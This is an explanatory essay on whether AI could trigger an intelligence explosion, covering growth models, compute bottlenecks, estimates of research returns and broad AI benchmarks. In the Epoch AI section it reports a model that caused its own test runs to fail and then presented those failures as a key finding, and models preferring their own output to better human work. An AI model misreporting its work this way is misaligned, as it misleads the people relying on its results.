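Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to research. They divide the search for new ideas into many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, and let machines do some of them. They call such tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total research output.

If automation stops at any share below 100% and ideas get harder to find, research gets a one-time, permanent boost, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth is faster, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, but it is still steady. In this model, growth becomes infinite in finite time only once machines do every research task.

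An elasticity of exactly 1 is an exception, because automating a large enough share of tasks is then sufficient for an explosion. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, an explosion can happen with machines doing half the tasks in research and half in producing goods, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. (Trammell later found a mistake in the proof and supplied a correct one.) Aghion and colleagues still treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. If it were above 1, they argue, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating machines would make growth explode without further automation. This argument is reasonable for a whole economy, but it does not settle how easily researchers can replace chips inside an AI company.

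They also describe a bottleneck that would remain even after full automation, because some essential input may be hard to improve. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. The laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can get, even for a superintelligent machine.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the effect of weak links in the United States. In their model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and machines take over more tasks as they improve. They set the elasticity at 0.3. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". From its answers, they calculated that machines'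 productivity at a given task had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's in private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. The private-business figure drops to 0.1 points if automation went at half the pace ChatGPT reported.

With an elasticity this low, even an unlimited supply of some things adds little to GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became unlimited, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

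In their simulations, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In the March 2026 version, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. These numbers are preliminary. In the slides for a talk that May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in the second case reaches 13% by 2040.

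Two of their findings suggest that not everything depends on the last task. In the slow case, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will keep 3% of them forever. A permanent block of human tasks prevents an explosion, but in the fast case growth explodes even if people always have something left to do, as long as their share of the tasks keeps shrinking towards zero.

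The slow pace of change in these simulations is weaker evidence about AI research than about GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy produces ideas from the same goods as everything else, so in their model machines take over research at the same pace as electrical work and kindergarten teaching. In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, AI automates AI research years before most other jobs. Their assumption rules this out.

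Jones's most vivid evidence for weak links has a similar limitation. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his remark that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks, though nobody is 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that an abundance of one input can raise productivity surprisingly little. But the dispute is about machines that can do the remaining tasks, which computers could not do at all for most of that period.

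A blogger who heard Jones speak makes this objection in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger cites an elasticity of 0.2 from Jones's work, lower than the 0.3 in the March version, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do general physical and mental work, which cannot be worked out from the elasticity. But the blogger goes too far in dismissing the elasticity. The post concedes that energy and other physical limits would still hold growth back, and how much they did so would again depend on how easily other things could replace them.

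Tadepalli applies the same kind of model to AI research alone. Research tasks are again complements (the elasticity is below 1), but the share that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage with each 1% rise in the technology. The pace of automation therefore depends on the AI's own progress, and the human share never has to reach zero. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

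### Computing power for experiments

Even an AI that could do every research task would need computers to test its ideas. Economics papers now often treat this problem separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, distinguishes shortages of human labour from shortages of three kinds of computing power: for running the AI researchers, for their experiments, and for training the next system. The basic software model includes the chips that run the AI researchers but not the chips they would need for their experiments.

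In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. Their model combines the two into research effort through a production function like the one above. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the condition for a software explosion is the same as in the basic model. If it is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

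The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers can replace each other. The elasticity estimated this way was 2.58, well above 1.

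But the largest models also grew, and researchers may learn little about a huge model from an experiment on a tiny one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models as the input instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than salaries, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

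| Data used | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu's model does not allow a negative elasticity, though their main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But calculating prices differently lowers even the favourable estimate to 0.89, and computing power stops an explosion if the elasticity is below 1. The estimate is only about one standard error below that threshold.

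The second estimate has a more serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for how much computing each company used for research. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the data cannot show the effect of changes in that number. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate may be too high, since companies also bought more computing because larger models worked better, and would have bought some of it at any price.

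Both estimates also come from years when computing power per researcher was rising. In a software explosion it would fall sharply, as more and more AI researchers shared the same chips. Even with perfect data, an elasticity estimated while computing power per researcher was rising might not hold when it is falling.

Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would slow progress, and for that reason cut its estimate of the returns to software research from roughly 1–4 to 0.5–2. It still thinks AI researchers could find ways around this limit. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so a laptop might eventually run experiments the size of GPT-3. Researchers could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop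 unpromising runs early, or concentrate on prompting and scaffolding, which need few large experiments. They might even abandon machine learning for a method that needs less trial and error, although this is much more speculative.

Whether the first of these would work depends on how large experiments need to be. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments of the old size. But if it also uses the gain to make its best system ten times larger in effective terms, near-frontier experiments become ten times larger too, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu, who make this point in a footnote, add that learning from small models raises the number of useful experiments once, but does not change the conditions for an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at such learning. Forethought's laptop example is therefore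 convincing only if experiments of a fixed size stay informative as the best systems grow.

Choosing better experiments can also speed up research only to a limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time, each for a fixed time. A more intelligent researcher is more likely to pick the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. A researcher who always picks the best one can be at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time, however many useless hypotheses there are. When each test took 100 times as long, even the researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

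The tenfold limit in this simulation follows from the starting figure of one tenth, which Luuk did not measure from any real researcher. The simulated researcher also cannot invent a quicker test, which Forethought expects AI to do. But Luuk is right that once a researcher wastes no experiments, only faster, cheaper or more informative ones can speed up the work. Luuk agrees that this limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital.

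Computing power is still the most credible bottleneck proposed for a software explosion, because it would remain even after AI can do everything a researcher does. It would very probably make the loop slower than the basic model implies, but the available estimates are too poor to show whether it would stop the loop from accelerating.

### Which failed tasks matter

A task that AI fails can hold back an intelligence explosion only if AI research requires it and researchers cannot work around it. These conditions exclude much of what a broad test covers, at least for a software explosion.

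The loop may still be very fast even if people do the task. If people had to do 5% of today's work at today's speed, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast, enough to count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. Leaving the task to people fails as a solution only if the task is a large share of the work or grows along with everything else. AI has already raised programmers' output of code far more than their output of finished software, as one would expect if the other steps now take most of the time.

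The task also has to stay hard for AI. Jones observes that computers can invert a matrix at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI research plainly cannot be done without choosing hypotheses. The failed-task argument would be strong if AI remained bad at this for decades, but if AI learned to do it within a year or two of mastering the rest, the delay would hardly affect the forecast. Repeated tests of that skill could distinguish these cases, though a single test result cannot.

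The failed-task argument does not apply to computing power, because a shortage of chips is not a task an AI can fail. A system could pass every part of a broad test and still have too few chips for its experiments.

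## The historical record of returns to research

Even an AI that passes every test of research skill will make slower and slower progress if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Nobody can observe how hard future improvements will be to find, so people estimate it from past research.

The returns to research can be estimated by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. If the technology improves by 20% a year while the effort grows by 10% a year, the technology doubles about twice for every doubling of effort, so the returns are about 2. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if this figure is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

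### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues ask whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed rate. They define research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. They treat this as steady growth of 35% a year.

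To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided the total by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

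The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts. It is eightfold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 347-fold for Intel alone. Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Undercounting the research of early firms would exaggerate the fall, so Bloom and colleagues took care to include companies that are no longer well known.

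"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity was falling in almost every area it examined. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the United States economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

This measure counts only percentage improvements. If the same researchers added the same number of transistors to a chip every year, their productivity by this measure would fall. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that in some ways a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

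### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

Thorstad uses this record to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad attributes this to good ideas becoming harder to find, though approvals per dollar also depend on what regulators demand and what clinical trials cost.

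He doesn't think AI researchers would escape the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. He argues that even a slow decline in productivity would become a large obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement.

The usual reply is that falling productivity does not prevent acceleration if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Moore's law illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density rose about three-million-fold, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Density grew about 35% a year and research effort 6.8%, which gives returns of about 5. If the chip designers had been programs whose number rose in proportion to chip density, there would have been three million times as many by 2014, when 18 times as many were enough to keep up the pace. Progress would have accelerated greatly despite the 18-fold fall in productivity.

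This calculation makes the case for an explosion look stronger than it is. The spending paid for equipment as well as people, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less. Returns also look much lower in other fields. Research effort in the American economy as a whole grew by 4.3% a year, faster than productivity, so the returns were below 1.

The reply does not refute Thorstad, because he offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a proof. The others are the extraordinary nature of the claim, bottlenecks, physical limits, and the small gains in intelligence that more computing has produced. He accepts that some arguments for an explosion already use models with falling productivity, and he reasonably asks their supporters for strong evidence that growth would still be fast enough. But his point about many rounds of self-improvement adds little, since the number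 of AI researchers also compounds over those rounds. Physical limits will stop progress at some point, so returns must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues accept. A sceptic has to show that they are below 1 already or would fall below it early on.

### Exponential computing and linear gains

Thorstad bases the last of his five reasons on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Since 1990, the computing power used in these fields had grown by 38% to 145% a year, and it accounted for at least half of the improvement in results. Thorstad says the results improved only linearly, so exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in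 2022 as in 1972, and that many people would find it implausible to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Ord's objection is that Elo ratings, the usual measure of progress in chess and Go, are logarithmic. An advantage of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every ten years:

| Years | Rating advantage | Odds of beating the opponent | Expected score |
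|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in rating points, exponential when measured in odds, and levels off when measured in expected score. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is best.

This answer works well for chess and Go, but it does not obviously help with weather forecasting, where nobody has a similar reason to think the usual measures are logarithms of something more basic. Thorstad also invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is such a measure. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. But people who believe in an intelligence explosion can't draw much support from this growth if they accept Ord's point, because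 the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line.

A better measure for the feedback loop is one whose scale has a practical meaning, such as how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can run. Thompson and colleagues' finding is also about what people gain by adding computing power, but in a software explosion computing power stays fixed.

### Estimates for AI software

In the Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the returns to research on software itself. Their main evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, where the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated returns of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It made similar estimates for four other kinds of software.

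| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate twice. They thought returns might be up to twice as high after counting improvements such as better scaffolding, which multiply the gains from better training. They thought returns might plausibly double again after counting new abilities, which efficiency measures partly miss. They then halved the resulting range to allow for fixed hardware. Neither doubling is based on a measurement. Without the doublings, the same halving would lower the image recognition estimate to 0.7, and progress would slow down.

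In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of the returns to research in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

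A count of papers about language misses much of the relevant research, such as the work on image recognition that produced techniques language models now use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. Computing took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. These figures give returns of about 0.96.

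All of these estimates come from years when researchers had growing computing power. If computing power stayed fixed, only the researchers' input, which carries a third of the weight, would keep growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate should then fall to a third of its value, which puts all the central estimates below 1. Their calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that elasticity are far apart, one above 1 and one below, so the true reduction could be much smaller or much larger.

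### Newer estimates from 2026

Chan and colleagues apply Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to a scenario in which AI does all the research, returns stay at the estimated levels, and computing is not a bottleneck. They find that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. This timing depends on λ, which averages 1.40 in the estimates, meaning that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That value is surprisingly high, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Halving both λ and β would leave the returns unchanged but lengthen the 17 months to about 32.

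Tadepalli's October 2026 estimates separate two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. In this model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons and took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

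That figure is close to 50%, and it would probably be lower if the model allowed for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore reduce the uncertainty a good deal by publishing better measurements of efficiency progress.

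*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback loop already is, while people still do much of the research. By its rough calculation, progress would accelerate without any growth in computing power or staff if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the productivity gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

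### From human researchers to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of past returns would describe human researchers whose computers kept getting more powerful. Some software advances depend on that growth. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new supply of easy discoveries. If the stock of computers stopped growing, that supply would stop too, and returns would be lower than the historical record implies.

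The equations may also fail at the speeds an explosion would involve. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote his model for an economy where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while the AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The existing estimates also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a system, but the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns to the two kinds of efficiency are.

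Other differences favour AI. A growing field of human research may have to hire less talented people, whereas a company can make as many copies of its best AI researcher as its computers can run. Human inventors have been getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, which Bloom and colleagues mention as evidence that people have to learn more and more before they can contribute. Thorstad grants that AI would cope better with this burden. AI researchers could also become more capable as they become more numerous, and estimates based only on the number of researchers would then understate the returns.

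It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. The dependence on growing computing power seems the most serious problem, because it affects nearly all the data and nobody has observed modern AI research without that growth. Ho and Whitfill propose to study it directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few organisations have enough computing power to run that test at the scale of the best systems.

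## Tests of AI across many kinds of task

The failed-task argument depends on AI systems failing broad tests. In late 2026 they still failed some, but on others their scores had risen from almost zero to high within months. The tests differ in what they require, whom they compare the systems with, and how they combine many results into one verdict.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

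*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, presents the test that best fits the argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten domains of ability, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores correlate in people.

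| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
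| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, storing new memories. Developers get around that weakness by putting everything relevant, such as all the code for a project, into the text the model reads each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

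The human baseline, a score of 100%, describes someone highly proficient in every tested area rather than a measured average. A college degree does not guarantee that proficiency. Aguilera Briones notes another gap in the definition, which does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. That would matter for a machine expected to run its own research.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. The zero for memory is therefore evidence about GPT-5, and anyone who cites it as evidence about the models of late 2026 is assuming that memory has not improved.

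### Puzzles, games and expert questions

In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. They reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

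ARC Prize released the next version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 game-like environments. As the blogger ddxgz explains, these come with no instructions, rules or stated goal, so a player has to experiment to learn how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored below 1% at launch. Newer models did no better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

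Later that year, OpenAI's launch page for a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to a check by ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

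MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, explains that the adapted setup used for GPT-6 Astra preserves the model's reasoning from one step of a game to the next. Older models played without this help, so the standard setup is the fair one for comparing models. But a company using AI to do research would choose whatever setup worked best, so the adapted score is more relevant for predicting what such a system could do. The 30-point difference also shows that some apparent failures of reasoning happened because the model's earlier reasoning was not preserved.

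Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge with graduate-level questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) lists early 2025 scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. This filtering made low scores certain, so they showed that hard questions existed, but not what share of expert questions a model would fail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam has no ordinary human baseline because no single person is an expert in all these subjects, and a model that scored 50% would know far more than any one of the specialists who wrote it.

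### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects from freelance platforms in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The projects took people over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. People had already completed the projects professionally, so their work serves as the human baseline.

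At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale AI puts Manus's earnings at $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, so those projects were cheaper than average. Among the failures, 45.6% involved work below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files, including truncated videos and empty folders. An empty folder may only mean that the agent could not save or export its work, which is probably easier to fix than a poor design.

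### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In an earlier essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the tests as AI improves. Ho tried this with tasks from his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed all of them.

Epoch AI then extended the idea to other people's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

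Hong and her co-authors warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch AI's style from many examples, it included too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

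In November, Epoch AI published results for six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models came closest to that standard when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

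The last weakness seems particularly relevant to recursive self-improvement. A system that works without people has to judge whether its latest attempt is better than the one before, and it will make mistakes if it consistently prefers its own work. Epoch AI's tasks also resemble AI research more than most freelance projects do, because much of Epoch AI's work is running experiments on AI models and interpreting the results.

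The test is harsher than it may sound, for two reasons. Epoch AI applies its own standards, and another employer might accept work that Epoch AI would send back. Epoch AI also drops tasks that AI has learned to do. Before the October results came out, it had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, models will continue to fail nearly all the remaining ones, however many they have learned to do. The number of tasks passed is therefore a poor measure of progress, and the average scores and descriptions of mistakes are more useful.

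### Task length and repeated failure

To measure a system's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, fits a curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Suppose a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, but someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks of up to about an hour.

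METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. If that horizon doubled every four to seven months, as Tadepalli estimates, it would reach between 6 and 27 hours by November 2026. This extrapolation roughly matches the performance of the strongest models by then, which often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Horizons this long are hard to measure because METR needs tasks that take people several days and has to know how long people actually spend on them. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would leave other abilities untested.

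Zhan and colleagues call their count of wrong answers before a right one the Survival Game. They sort systems into three levels by whether the mean and the variance of this count are finite. Suppose the chance of more than n failures shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α:

- If α is 1 or less, both the mean and the variance are infinite. Zhan and colleagues call this the Limited Level and compare it to blindly listing possible answers.
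- If α is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is not. This is the Capable Level.
- If α is above 2, both are finite. This is the Autonomous Level, at which a system finds answers reliably enough to work alone.

On complex tasks, AI was mostly at the Limited Level. The measure gives almost no weight to questions a system gets right immediately and depends mostly on the rare ones it gets wrong repeatedly. That is sensible for a self-driving car but less so for research, where a scientist who can't solve one problem moves on to another, and where a thousand failed attempts may not matter much if a computer can check them.

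They project that a system would need 10²⁶ parameters to reach the Autonomous Level in general language tasks. Loading such a model would take 5 × 10¹⁵ of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together would be worth about 40 million times as much as Apple. They argue that the number is so large because in many human tasks a slight change in the situation calls for a completely different response, so a system that imitates old answers has little success.

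Later results make this hard to believe as a general account. The language tasks tested in the Survival Game included mathematics, where a small change to a problem often changes the answer completely. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and that it has helped to solve long-open problems. The chips it used were worth nowhere near 40 million times as much as Apple. These results show that imitation with a larger model was not the only way to make progress, though they don't show what level GPT-6 Astra would reach in the Survival Game.

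### How the scoring decides the verdict

If a system scores 95% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, whether it counts as close to general intelligence depends on how the tester combines the scores. The geometric mean in the table is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 95%, one at 0% | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
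| Nine domains at 95%, one at 5% | 86% | 71% | 5% |
| All ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first system is well ahead of the third by the arithmetic mean, but by the other two measures it is as bad as a system that can do nothing. The geometric mean also makes the first two systems look completely different, although they differ by five percentage points in one domain.

*A Definition of AGI* takes the arithmetic mean of its scores. The paper warns that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends reporting the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scored 90% on processing speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next.

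A stricter method comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, who combines the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ with a generalised mean:

M = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean at p = −1. For GPT-5, whose earlier total was 58%, Fourati gets 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Averaging over the range of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

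A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of that number largely determines the result. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. By the same calculation, raising GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% would lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%, but the arithmetic mean by only three points. Someone relying on the geometric mean could therefore see a sudden leap in general intelligence when only one ability had improved.

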